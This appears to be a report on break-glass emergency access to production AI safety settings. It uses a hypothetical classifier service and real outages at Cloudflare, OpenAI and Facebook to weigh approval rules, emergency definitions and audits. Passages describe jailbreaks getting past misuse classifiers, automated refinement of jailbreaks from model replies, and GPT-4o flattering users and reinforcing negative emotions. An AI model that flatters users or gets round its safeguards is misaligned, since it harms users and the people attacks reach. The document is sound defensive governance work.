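On 2 July 2019, a faulty firewall rule overloaded Cloudflare's servers worldwide. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, recalls a colleague reporting that 80% of traffic was gone. At 14:02 UTC the team discussed using a "global terminate", a worldwide kill switch for a single component. But Cloudflare's login service was down, so the engineers could not get into their control panel and had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. They ran the command at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal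 by 14:09. The access problem may have caused the five-minute delay in running the command, which was almost a fifth of the 27-minute outage.

Approval can be much quicker than that, and Beekley and Bird's team gets it in about a minute. Few emergencies are so severe that a minute's delay outweighs the benefit of a second person's review.

Invented numbers for Tern illustrate the comparison. Suppose each minute in which Tern refuses nearly everyone does one unit of harm. Suppose also that one emergency change in 20 is a bad one that a reviewer would have stopped, and that each bad change does 1,000 units of harm. Acting alone then causes 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50 units of harm on average. Waiting a minute for a colleague causes one unit, so the engineer should wait. Waiting from 3 a.m. until the day shift starts at 6 a.m. causes 180 units, so the engineer should act.

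The result depends heavily on how much harm a bad change can do. If the engineer restores service by switching off the misuse classifier, Tern might help someone carry out a serious attack. If a bad change does 10,000 units of harm, acting alone does 500 units of harm on average, and it is better to leave Tern refusing people until morning. The harm from a mistaken emergency change can also grow by the minute until somebody notices it.

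### Whether a colleague can be reached

A company can largely solve the problem of sleeping approvers by paying more people to be on call. Cloudflare already had reliability engineers around the world in 2019, so somebody was always on duty. Tern would have to pay for a second engineer at night.

Suppose Tern has three approvers, any one of whom can approve a change. Each answers in time with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail to answer in time is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so approval arrives in time with probability 0.999.

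However, all three use the same approval system. If that system is down 1% of the time, the probability of timely approval falls to 0.99 × 0.999, or about 0.989. Failures rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 11 in 1,000. Adding a fourth approver would hardly help, because the probability can't exceed 0.99 while everyone depends on that system.

The same method gives the figures for other arrangements:

| Approvals needed | Approval system | Calculation | Probability of timely approval |
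|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | Never down | 1 − 0.1³ | 0.999 |
| One of three | Down 1% of the time | 0.99 × 0.999 | 0.989 |
| Two of three | Down 1% of the time | 0.99 × 0.972 | 0.962 |
| All three | Down 1% of the time | 0.99 × 0.729 | 0.722 |
| One of three | Down 1% of the time, with a separate backup that works 95% of the time | 0.9995 × 0.999 | 0.9985 |

A backup system recovers most of what the shared system lost. Requiring more approvals makes a delay much more likely.

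These figures are probably too optimistic. Approvers in one time zone sleep at the same hours, and if each has a 50% chance of answering at 3 a.m., the chance that at least one does is 0.875, even if the approval system never fails. The 1% is also an average over the year, whereas Tern needs emergency approval when something has already broken. If the same fault takes down the approval system in one emergency out of five, the probability of timely approval falls to about 0.8. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and Shipitsyn in a book by Google engineers, warns that a company's access control services must not become a single point of failure for all remote access.

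### OpenAI's lockout in December 2024

A lockout is a failure that also disables the tools or logins needed to repair it. OpenAI had one on 11 December 2024. The company runs its services on Kubernetes, software that manages programs across groups of servers called clusters. Engineers administer each cluster through its control plane. That afternoon, a new monitoring service overloaded the control planes of most of the large clusters, according to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

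Alerts went off at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers had found the cause by 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. They needed to remove the monitoring service but could do so only through the control plane, which was too overloaded to respond.

The engineers improvised three remedies at once. They shrank the clusters to reduce the load, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new requests, and added capacity to the servers that handled those requests. Eventually they regained enough control to remove the service. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m., 80 minutes after they found the cause, and the last at 7:38. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* observes that one of these remedies could easily have made the outage worse.

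OpenAI acknowledged that it could not guarantee access to an overloaded control plane, and promised to build "break-glass mechanisms" that would let engineers reach it in any circumstances. This is a broader use of the term than usual, because the engineers already had permission to make the change but lacked a route to the control plane that would keep working under heavy load. Such a route could still require two people's approval.

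OpenAI had a similar problem on 10 June 2025, when a routine operating system update cut many of its servers off from the network. Availability of its API fell to 75%. Recovery took longer because OpenAI had no break-glass tool for quickly reconnecting the servers. The December promise was about access to control planes, so this outage does not show that OpenAI broke it. But a company may need several emergency routes, because different failures cut off different systems.

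### Cloudflare's access problems in 2025

Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products, so a failure of its network can lock out the people trying to repair it. On 18 November 2025, a faulty configuration file disrupted the network and brought down Access, the company's login product. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that most attempts to log in through Access failed until engineers put a bypass in place at 13:05 UTC, more than an hour and a half after the first errors. People already logged in were unaffected. Many customers could not reach the dashboard where they change their settings, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed.

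Cloudflare's network failed again on 5 December. In both outages, security systems kept staff from tools they needed, according to the company's *Code Orange* (2025). Circular dependencies also slowed the work, because some internal systems relied on the network the engineers were trying to fix.

Cloudflare has not said how many minutes of delay these access problems caused. Diagnosis caused some of the delay in November. The team at first suspected an attack and was not confident of the real cause until around 13:37, half an hour after the Access bypass. The main disruption ended at 14:30. Faster access might have helped with the diagnosis, but it would not have removed the whole delay.

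Enough colleagues seem to have been available in each of these lockouts. In 2019, Cloudflare's London engineers gathered in a conference room while others dialled in, and in 2024 OpenAI had enough people to pursue several remedies at once. Both companies needed a way into their systems that did not depend on the parts that had failed. These cases are good evidence for building a separate emergency route, but weaker evidence for letting one person use it alone.

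### The case for requiring approval anyway

For Google's most security-critical services, an engineer can skip a second person's approval only in a lockout. A security team later checks every grant. For lockouts, Google generates special keys through a separate, auditable process and stores them offline on tamper-resistant hardware. An engineer can use them to open a command-line session on a server without anyone's approval, and the system records a full transcript.

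Under Google's rule, a sleeping approver does not count as a lockout, so Tern's engineer would have to keep calling people. A company as large as Google can have somebody awake at all hours, but the rule is much harder to follow at a company with one engineer on call.

A company can require a second person's approval without requiring the whole normal procedure. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer can safely skip the version control and code review systems during an incident if a colleague approves the action directly. This is faster and still avoids broad unilateral access. A company can also restrict where emergency access works. Barrett and colleagues recommend "panic rooms" for failures of Google's usual network access controls. These are physically secured places from which engineers can use the break-glass mechanism.

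Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, want several people to approve emergency access. Their paper is mainly about data enclaves, isolated environments that give a user a limited set of data for a limited time. They object to the common practice of giving a few emergency accounts powerful standing access, which attackers can steal. In their design, an emergency account can only request access. Once several authorized people approve the request, the system grants a very short just-in-time elevation and alerts the security team.

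This is a good argument against standing emergency privileges, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. Bistolfi and colleagues say that attackers who broke into Microsoft used exactly this type of account. But earlier in the paper they describe the account as an old test account that had gained privileges over the years, and they do not show that anyone kept it for emergencies. They also do not explain how the approvers would grant access if the approval system were down. Two of the three work for AlienGiraffe AI, and the third advises it.

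Engineers at Oracle have described a way around that problem for the company's cloud service. They keep an encrypted emergency key in a password-protected store. One person has the store's password, another can decrypt the key, and a third manages the system that holds the store. All three have to cooperate to use the key, but they do not need an online approval system. They replace the key afterwards.

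On 4 October 2021 a maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug. The failure also broke many of the company's internal repair tools, and the separate network meant for emergencies was down too. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed their entry and the equipment was hard to modify even by hand. After this severe lockout, Facebook (2021) still judged that much better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event, but it gave no figures for either.

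### The case for acting alone

Every additional approver is another person who may be unreachable. If each of Oracle's three keyholders is independently available with probability 0.9, the chance of reaching all three is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A company that uses this method as its only emergency route has to accept that the method will sometimes fail.

Even Google, with its large staff and elaborate approval software, lets one person act alone in a lockout in case it needs to. Beekley and Bird add that an engineer with direct access can handle problems that automation doesn't cover, which are especially common during incidents, although the same access increases the harm from a mistake or a stolen account.

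An official way to act alone also leaves a record. If Tern's engineer has no official way to do so and the service has been failing for two hours, the engineer may make an unauthorized change by hand, and reviewers might never find out.

Either side could apply different rules to different changes. Tern could let a lone engineer restore the previous version of the classifier or lower the blocking threshold, since a mistake would mostly result in some refused requests. It could require a second person to switch the classifier off, even at 3 a.m., and pay someone to be available for that call. It could also have any change an engineer makes alone revert after two hours unless a colleague approves it. This would limit the damage from a bad change, but the automatic reversion could bring back the outage if nobody woke up in time to approve the fix.

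A lockout needs its own arrangement. Tern could keep an emergency key offline in two places and split the power to use it between two people in each place. If the company is too small for that, one person may have to hold the key. Tern would then have to rely on secure storage and a full record of every session to protect it, as Google does.

### The cost of widening access

Before 2026, only a handful of people at Cloudflare could use its break-glass routes, which gave access to few tools. The company concluded that more people needed emergency access during an outage. It reviewed the tools engineers use to inspect, debug and change its systems, and by May 2026 it had built backup authorization for 18 important services. Cloudflare has not said how many people can now use the break-glass routes, or whether they need a second person's approval.

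Giving more people break-glass access makes it more likely that one of them is awake and able to reach the system. It also creates more accounts for attackers to steal and more opportunities for error. Barrett and colleagues warn that broad break-glass access often bypasses some or all of the usual safety checks. Google's record partly supports this concern. Joyner and colleagues report that Google's internal analysis of outages from 2015 to 2018 attributed a meaningful fraction of them, though not most, to one person taking an action that no safety check covered. They do not give the percentage or say how many of these actions took place during emergencies.

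Czapiński and Wolafka's formula, with the same 0.1% risk per person, gives about a 0.5% chance of a major outage if five people have access and about an 18% chance if 200 do. People use emergency access much less often than ordinary access, so the real figures should be lower, but the risk still rises with each person added. A company can offset some of that risk by giving the wider group fewer powers. At Tern, for instance, 20 people might be able to restore an earlier classifier, while only two could switch the classifier off.

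Deciding how long emergency credentials should last involves a similar compromise. Credentials that expire quickly are safer if stolen, but they may run out during a long outage, when the system that renews them is also down. Joyner and colleagues therefore recommend making emergency credentials last longer than any outage the company expects, despite the extra security risk. They also warn against issuing credentials on a fixed schedule, because an outage might begin just before the current ones expire. In 2019 some Cloudflare engineers found that they had lost access because a security feature had disabled the credentials of people who rarely used the control panel.

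### Drills

Emergency access can fail because people don't know how to use it. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a surge of requests brought down Google's internal password manager in September 2012. The service had not had an outage in its five years, so the engineer on call had no experience of such a failure.

After the 2019 outage, Graham-Cumming listed poor training on the bypass among the causes of the slow recovery. Six years later, Cloudflare again promised more frequent exercises. It began with small teams, and on 7 April 2026 more than 200 staff took part in a drill across its engineering department. Cloudflare says such drills help engineers use the emergency routes under pressure. But it has not published how long participants took to gain access or how many failed, and attendance alone does not show that recovery would be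 faster next time.

For years before its 2021 lockout, Facebook had run "storm" drills in which it deliberately took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. The drills helped engineers bring services back gradually, without a surge of traffic causing new crashes. But the company had never simulated the loss of its entire internal network, which had locked its engineers out.

Joyner and colleagues suggest setting a maximum time between drills and having team leaders remind anyone who is overdue. A leader can excuse people who regularly do equivalent work. They also recommend making emergency procedures as similar as possible to everyday ones, so that people under stress can rely on habit. They prefer to release emergency changes through the normal system running at full speed, because engineers then test the emergency system every day.

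Tern could adopt this for its staged rollouts by letting an engineer shorten the stages in an emergency. It would still need a separate route for when the rollout system itself was down. Engineers would have to practise using that route with the normal login system switched off, or they might not discover that the route depended on it.

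## What counts as an emergency

An engineer who breaks the glass declares an emergency, so a company has to decide what the word covers. A workable definition has three conditions. An engineer may change production AI configuration without the usual approval if:

1. serious harm is under way or about to happen,
2. the normal path would take too long to prevent much of it, and
3. the change is likely to reduce it.

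All three conditions must hold for each change, because engineers often make several changes during one incident and some of them can wait. Each condition is also vague enough that two sensible engineers could disagree about it during an incident.

### How serious the harm is

In an outage, engineers can measure harm roughly by counting the requests that fail. Jailbreaks are harder to grade. After it restored access to its Fable 5 model in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

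- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can find it

The last two measure how soon harm could occur. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for discoverability, but if it gives attackers nothing they don't already have, the scoring stops and the result is 0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

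Even well-informed people can disagree about severity. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the US government responded with export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone from 12 June until 1 July. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow, while officials stressed that a highly credible partner had reported it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code.

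Those tests come from a company with an interest in the answer, but they point to a real difficulty with the definition, which is that someone can get past a safeguard without doing serious harm. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak may only get those requests through.

Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately once it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Few engineers would dispute that this is an emergency, but a company that uses a severity scale like this still has to choose the lowest level that justifies skipping approval. An on-call engineer may also have to guess the level before anyone has tested the jailbreak.

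### Whether the normal path is too slow

Tern's normal path takes about 40 minutes during office hours. Whether that is too slow depends on how much harm occurs in that time and whether a faster approved route exists, such as a colleague's direct approval.

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 shows why the test has to apply to each change. TechInformed, a technology news site, reported that the React team had rated a flaw in its software 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. Cloudflare had already released rules to block attacks. Its engineers then began raising the amount of each request that the firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, to protect more customers. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, and switching it off caused the outage.

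Fixing the flaw was urgent, but switching off the tool was not, since Cloudflare did not need the tool at the time. The engineers used a kill switch that had worked in several earlier incidents, but they had never applied it to a rule that triggers another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none and crashed. Cloudflare does not report that anyone skipped an approval. The case shows how engineers responding to an attack can treat a side task as urgent when it could have waited.

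### Whether the change will help

In Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025, engineers had to act before they understood the cause. At 11:05 UTC, the company had changed the permissions on a database, which made a query return duplicate rows. The query built a file for Cloudflare's bot detector, listing the features, or clues, that a machine-learning model uses to tell automated visitors from people. The file normally had about 60 features, and the servers' software could handle at most 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit, and the software crashed.

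The symptoms were misleading. The database rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of its machines had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page runs on another company's equipment, but it happened to go down as well, adding to the team's suspicion of an attack. Prince reports that engineers tried to restore one affected service by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, neither of which could remove the bad file.

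A change can help before anyone has found the cause. At about 13:05 the engineers moved two services to an older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles incoming traffic. Errors fell, although the team was not yet sure of the cause. Requiring a full diagnosis would therefore be too strict. A company could instead ask the engineer to state the expected improvement and which measurement will show it, and to reverse the change if the improvement does not appear.

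OpenAI also acted on a partial explanation when GPT-4o became too flattering in April 2025. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who blamed the system prompt and called the new wording an "antidote". The old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. OpenAI later traced the problem mainly to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The prompt edit still quickly reduced much of the harm, whereas restoring the previous model took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

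OpenAI does not say who approved the edit, so it may have gone through ordinary review. Under the three conditions, the edit would have been a doubtful case for a bypass. The harm was real, since the model was encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. But OpenAI changed the prompt about two days after it finished releasing the update, so waiting another hour for a colleague to read the new wording would have made little difference.

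### Outages and active abuse

The three conditions are easier to check in an outage than during active abuse. Monitoring shows when requests start failing and when they stop. A successful jailbreak usually looks like ordinary traffic, because a classifier that recognized it would have blocked it. Evidence of the jailbreak is more likely to come from a public forum, an outside researcher or a later analysis of conversations.

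When Tern refuses a request, the harm falls on its own users, most of whom can try again in the morning. But if Tern helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have used Tern, and restoring the threshold afterwards will not undo the attack.

Attackers also adapt. If Tern lowers its threshold to 0.60, they may find wording that scores 0.55. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* describes an automated method, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute, that refines a jailbreak using only the system's replies. The institute needed six hours to find a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on many kinds of request. Anthropic's response to the Amazon report, which included a new classifier, took about two weeks. A quick threshold change can reduce the harm in the meantime, but the engineer cannot assume it will still work by morning.

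### The engineer's judgement or required evidence

The simplest policy is to let the on-call engineer decide. This is fast and covers problems that nobody predicted, but a tired engineer who wants the alarms to stop may count an inconvenience as serious harm.

A company can instead require an open incident, as Google does for access to some sensitive services. An open incident is weak evidence of an emergency if the engineer requesting access can open it. An incident opened by an automatic alert is stronger evidence, because it is based on a measurement made before anyone asked for access.

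Software can also check for the emergency itself. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, propose this for health records when a patient cannot consent. Their system works as follows:

1. A clinician logs in and identifies the patient with a biometric reading.
2. Medical devices send measurements such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen.
3. Each emergency state, such as a lack of oxygen, has a fixed rule that returns 1 if the measurements meet its criteria and 0 if they do not.
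4. A table links each active state to the categories of record that are relevant to it.
5. The system issues a signed digital token that names the clinician, the patient and the permitted categories, and that expires after a set time.
6. The database releases only episodes of care in those categories, and the system logs the use of the token.

The measurements therefore determine both whether the clinician gets in and how much the clinician can see. The clinician can see a category only if the table links it to at least one active state. If no rule returns 1, no state is active and this route releases nothing. That could be dangerous for a patient whose emergency does not show up in the measurements. Muslim and Grégoire tested the design in simulations with artificial data, so its effect on real emergencies is unknown.

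Tern could copy the structure. A rule might return 1 when Tern has refused more than half of all requests for five minutes, and the token might let the engineer restore the previous classifier, but nothing else, for 30 minutes. The November outage shows two ways such a rule could fail. Cloudflare's network recovered whenever a good file arrived, so a rule that needed five continuous minutes of failure might have switched off and on. A rule based on error messages would not have detected the problem on the older proxy, where customers saw no errors. Their visitors all received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away many real people.

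Machine-checked states work better for outages than for jailbreaks, because Tern has no measurement that reliably rises when its classifier misses something. The company could accept a working copy of the jailbreak as evidence of abuse. The engineer would run it against a test version of Tern, confirm that it produces dangerous answers and attach the result to the request. This takes a few minutes and shows whether the proposed threshold would block the jailbreak.

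### Four cases at Tern

The table applies the definition to four situations in which the engineer cannot quickly reach a colleague.

| Situation and proposed change | Serious harm? | Normal path too slow? | Likely to help? | Emergency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak is spreading. Lower the threshold to 0.60. | Yes, if the answers give attackers something new | Yes | Yes, until attackers adapt | Usually |
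| The classifier blocks nearly everyone. Switch it off. | Yes, if people depend on Tern | Yes | It restores service but removes protection | Yes, but a safer change may exist |
| A new system prompt causes bad answers. Restore the old one. | Depends on the answers | Depends on the answers | Very likely | Sometimes |
| A launch is an hour away. Turn on the new feature. | No | Possibly | It would meet the deadline | No |

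The failed classifier is the hardest case. Switching it off would end the refusals, but the engineer has to consider the harm that the missing safeguard might allow. If restoring the previous version would also bring Tern back, the emergency justifies doing that rather than switching the classifier off. The definition should therefore cover a change only if it reduces total harm and no less risky change would do nearly as well.

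If a bad prompt makes Tern tell people to stop taking their medicine, the engineer should restore the old prompt at once, but one that only makes Tern long-winded can wait for a reviewer. Restoring the old prompt is safer in an emergency than writing a new one, because the old prompt has already passed review and run in production. The old prompt may still fail if another part of the system has changed since, so the engineer should check a few answers afterwards.

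The launch deadline is not an emergency because missing it would lose the company money and embarrass it but would not seriously harm anyone. Some managers will disagree, because NIST's examples of emergencies include threats to critical business functions, and an ambitious team could describe almost any launch that way. If the company counts lost revenue as serious harm, it should set a minimum loss in advance, or every overdue change may qualify.

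### Letting tightening changes skip approval

A company might avoid some of these arguments with a simpler rule that lets one engineer tighten a safeguard alone but requires a second person to loosen it. Supporters of this rule argue that a mistaken tightening, at worst, would probably make Tern refuse harmless requests until users complained, which they soon would, whereas a mistaken loosening may help someone cause lasting harm, possibly without anyone noticing. An insider who wants to misuse the model also gains much more from a weaker safeguard than from a stricter one.

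AI companies already accept a similar trade-off when they configure classifiers. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a larger safety margin than any earlier model, knowing that this would block more harmless requests. In biology, it expected many false positives in the near term and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Its draft jailbreak scale has the same bias, since reviewers may use their discretion to raise a severity level but not to lower it.

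However, tightening can also do harm. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Some of those requests may come from people fixing security flaws.

Suppose Tern receives 10,000 harmless requests an hour at night, and lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 raises the share it refuses from 0.5% to 4%. Between 3 a.m. and 6 a.m., Tern would refuse 30,000 × 0.035 = 1,050 more harmless requests. If the jailbreak would otherwise have produced 20 dangerous answers an hour, the change would prevent 60. That is justified if the answers would help someone attack a water supply, but not if they repeat what any search engine finds. A threshold near zero would refuse nearly all 30,000 harmless requests, which would amount to an outage. Tern could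 limit this harm by preventing a lone engineer from setting the threshold below 0.50.

A protective change can also break the system in ways unrelated to the threshold. Both Cloudflare outages began with security work, and Cloudflare says it sent bot-detector updates instantly to stay ahead of attackers. An engineer acting alone to tighten a safeguard therefore still needs a gradual rollout, or at least a quick test on a few servers.

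The rule can also stop engineers from quickly undoing their own mistakes. If an engineer lowers Tern's threshold to 0.60 and finds that it blocks far too many people, returning to 0.80 counts as loosening, so under a strict rule the engineer would have to wait for a colleague to undo the change. Tern could solve this by letting anyone on call return a setting to its last approved value, unless a reviewer has since approved the stricter one.

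Some changes are neither clearly tightening nor clearly loosening. When Fable 5 launched, users could not see its safeguards on the development of advanced language models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made them visible after complaints. Honest users could then tell when a safeguard had affected their work, but so could anyone trying to evade it, and automated jailbreaking methods rely on this kind of feedback. Similarly, switching off Cloudflare's testing tool neither strengthened nor weakened any customer's protection. OpenAI's prompt edit changed the model's manner without raising or lowering any numerical setting.

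Software can compare two thresholds, but it cannot reliably determine whether a rewritten paragraph makes a model safer. Restoring an old classifier may also remove protection against a jailbreak that the newer one catches. The simplest approach is to list the few changes that count as tightening, such as lowering a threshold within a set range, and treat everything else as loosening. Whether a change tightens or loosens then determines who has to approve it, but not whether there is an emergency. A needless tightening change at 2 p.m. should still wait for a reviewer.

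### Failing open and failing closed

A company can also decide in advance what happens when a safeguard breaks. The system can fail open, letting requests through unchecked, or fail closed, blocking them. Tern's faulty classifier has in effect failed closed, and switching it off would make Tern fail open.

Cloudflare's newer proxy failed closed in November, answering requests with errors because it could not read the bot detector's file. The company later concluded that the proxy should have let the traffic through, since the worst result would have been less accurate bot detection. By May 2026 Cloudflare's first choice was what it calls "fail stale", in which servers that cannot read a new configuration keep using the last one that worked. If no working version is available, the system fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced protection is better than no service for that product.

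Failing open can be risky even for ordinary websites. During the November outage, some of Cloudflare's customers routed their traffic around it to stay online. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, quoted by the news site Krebs on Security (2025), estimated that several well-known sites went without Cloudflare's protection for about eight hours. Attackers could see the switch in public internet records. One company Turner was advising had a huge increase in logged activity and did not yet know how much of it was malicious. Turner gave no count of successful attacks, so the extent of the harm is unclear.

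The balance is different for a misuse classifier, because a few hours of unrestricted help with weapons may be intolerable even if a few hours of extra bots would be acceptable. Fail stale suits Tern well, because last week's classifier still catches most misuse. If that version is broken too, Tern could send every request to a less capable model until morning, much as Anthropic reroutes requests to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5's classifiers block them. Users would get worse answers, but the engineer would not have to choose between refusing everyone and removing the safeguard.

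## What an after-the-fact review must establish

Break-glass access skips a second person's judgement, so the after-the-fact review has to supply it. The reviewer must decide whether the emergency use was justified and whether its changes should stand. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (European Commission, 2024; Official Journal of the EU, 2024) sets rules for how financial firms in the EU manage risks to their computer systems. It requires them to have procedures to document, re-evaluate, assess and approve emergency changes, including workarounds and patches, after staff have made them.

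A review has five questions to answer:

1. Was there an emergency?
2. Was the normal path unavailable, or too slow to prevent much of the harm?
3. Did the engineer's actions stay within what the emergency required?
4. Should the change stand?
5. What would make the next use of this kind unnecessary?

Reviewers should judge the engineer's decision to use break-glass access by what the engineer knew, or could quickly have found out, at the time. They should decide whether to keep the change based on what they know now. They may therefore need to reverse a change even though the access was justified, or keep one even though it was needless. If an engineer at Tern uses break-glass access at 2 p.m. to correct a false statement in the system prompt, the use is needless, but the correction should stay.

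Reviewers need a standard against which to judge whether an engineer went too far. Adriansyah, Van Dongen and Zannone (2013), in *Controlling Break-the-Glass through Alignment*, proposed measuring how far people's actions diverge from the process their organization has specified. Tern's procedure for a jailbreak might be to reproduce the attack on a test copy, lower the threshold and confirm that the attack now fails. If the engineer also exempted a customer from the classifier, that step would show up as a departure from the procedure. The measure cannot show whether a departure was sensible, and emergencies often require steps that no procedure covers.

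Google manually audits every emergency grant of its most sensitive production roles, mainly to reduce the number of future grants, for example by improving the administrative tools. If engineers repeatedly use emergency access for the same task, the normal tools probably lack a safe way to do it.

### What the record must hold

Reviewers depend on what the system saved at the time. For a change to Tern's settings, the record should include:

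- the engineer's identity, confirmed by a personal login
- the times of the emergency declaration, each change and any reversal
- the stated reason and the incident number
- the old and new value of each setting, and the traffic it affected
- any attempts to reach an approver
- the refusal rate and other measurements before and after the change
- the steps that would reverse it

Some of these items let reviewers undo the change as well as judge it. Povey (1999), in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix*, designed a system that lets users take unusual actions first and has an administrator check them later. Each action must write an entry to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The entry must contain enough information to reconstruct the action, along with the operation that would reverse it.

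The company also has to keep the material long enough for someone to examine it. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a default policy of keeping the readable source code for a deployed program for at least 18 months, even if the developer never submitted that code to the main repository. Tern could likewise keep the full text of every system prompt that has ever run.

Barrett and colleagues give an example of a useful log entry, one recording that an engineer released a configuration with a particular cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Anyone with a saved copy of the file can recompute it and confirm that this was the version released. If the release tool can only release configurations, the entry records the whole action, so the reviewer also knows that the engineer did nothing else with the tool.

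A log entry that records only that a session took place gives a reviewer almost nothing to check. Suppose Tern's log shows that the engineer opened a command-line session at 02:08 and closed it at 02:31. The threshold is now 0.60, but the entry would look the same if the engineer had also copied users' conversations during those 23 minutes. Even a full transcript can be hard to audit. Some programs redraw the whole screen, so the reviewer has to replay the session to read it, and several sessions can share one connection, which mixes up their records. Google feeds the commands from such sessions into software that looks for malicious behaviour, but concedes that this kind of detection is reactive and that people can evade it.

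### Reasons that software can check

The structured justifications that Barrett and colleagues prefer also help in a review. At Google, these justifications cite a bug, ticket or customer case number. When a support worker looks at payment details, for example, software can check that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. This would be much harder with free text, and Barrett and colleagues say the references have been essential to expanding Google's audits.

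Tern's software could check whether the incident was open at 02:10, whether it concerned the misuse classifier, and whether an automatic alert or the engineer had opened it. A valid incident number shows that there was an incident, but a person still has to decide whether the change was a reasonable response to it.

Some needless uses are easy to detect automatically. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that the company's deployment product logs every emergency override, even when the software would have satisfied the policy. A reviewer can then ask why the engineer bypassed a check that would not have stopped the deployment.

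### Knowledge and independence

Barrett and colleagues distinguish two kinds of audit at Google by their purpose. The first checks that engineers follow good practice. The team usually does this audit itself, for example by reviewing the past week's break-glass events at its weekly meeting. Teammates know what each action does and why someone might need it, so they can spot even well-disguised abuse. They may notice that a colleague keeps using break-glass access to reach something the job doesn't require. The meeting also puts social pressure on engineers to use the normal tools.

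The second kind of audit looks for security breaches, and Google tends to centralize it because an attacker may break into one team's systems to reach another's. Each team might see only one or two odd events and dismiss them, while a central group can connect events across teams. That group can also set tripwires, which are hidden alerts that few other employees know about.

A reviewer who knows the work well is rarely independent of the person who did it. Teammates may be friends of the engineer or may want the organization to look good. An outside auditor has less personal loyalty but will usually know less about the system and, as Barrett and colleagues point out, may want to be hired again. Tern could pair an engineer who maintains the classifier with someone from the security team. At a very small company, the only person who understands the classifier may be the one who changed it.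 The reviewer would have to rely partly on that engineer's explanation, which makes an exact record more important.

Tern also has to decide how many emergency uses to review. If reviewers examine a randomly chosen share *p* of uses and recognize a bad one with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* bad uses is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ᵏ, assuming the cases are independent. With a 10% sample and perfect reviewers, an insider who misuses the path once has a 90% chance of escaping notice, and one who misuses it five times has a 59% chance. Reviewing every use removes the sampling problem, but if reviewers recognize only half of bad changes, a single misuse still escapes half the time. Emergency use should be rare enough for Tern to review every case.

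### One change, from 02:10 to the next afternoon

The times and deadlines in this example are illustrative, and a company would have to choose its own. Tern's engineer faces the jailbreak that lowers the scores of dangerous requests to about 0.70.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:58 | A user reports the jailbreak. The engineer opens an incident and confirms on a test copy that the attack works. |
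| 02:05 | The engineer calls both approvers. Neither answers. |
| 02:10 | The engineer declares an emergency and lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60. The system saves both values, alerts the security team and sets the change to expire at 14:10. |
| 02:20 | The jailbreak no longer works. Refusals of harmless requests have risen from 0.5% to 4%. |
| 10:00 | A classifier engineer and a member of the security team review the change. |
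| 14:10 | The threshold returns to 0.80 unless the reviewers have approved another value. |

At 10:00 the reviewers begin with the incident record. The engineer opened it personally, so it is weak evidence of an emergency, but it includes the text of the jailbreak. The reviewers run the jailbreak against a test copy with the old threshold and get dangerous answers. The phone log shows two unanswered calls, and the configuration log shows that the engineer changed only one setting. On this evidence, the use of emergency access was justified.

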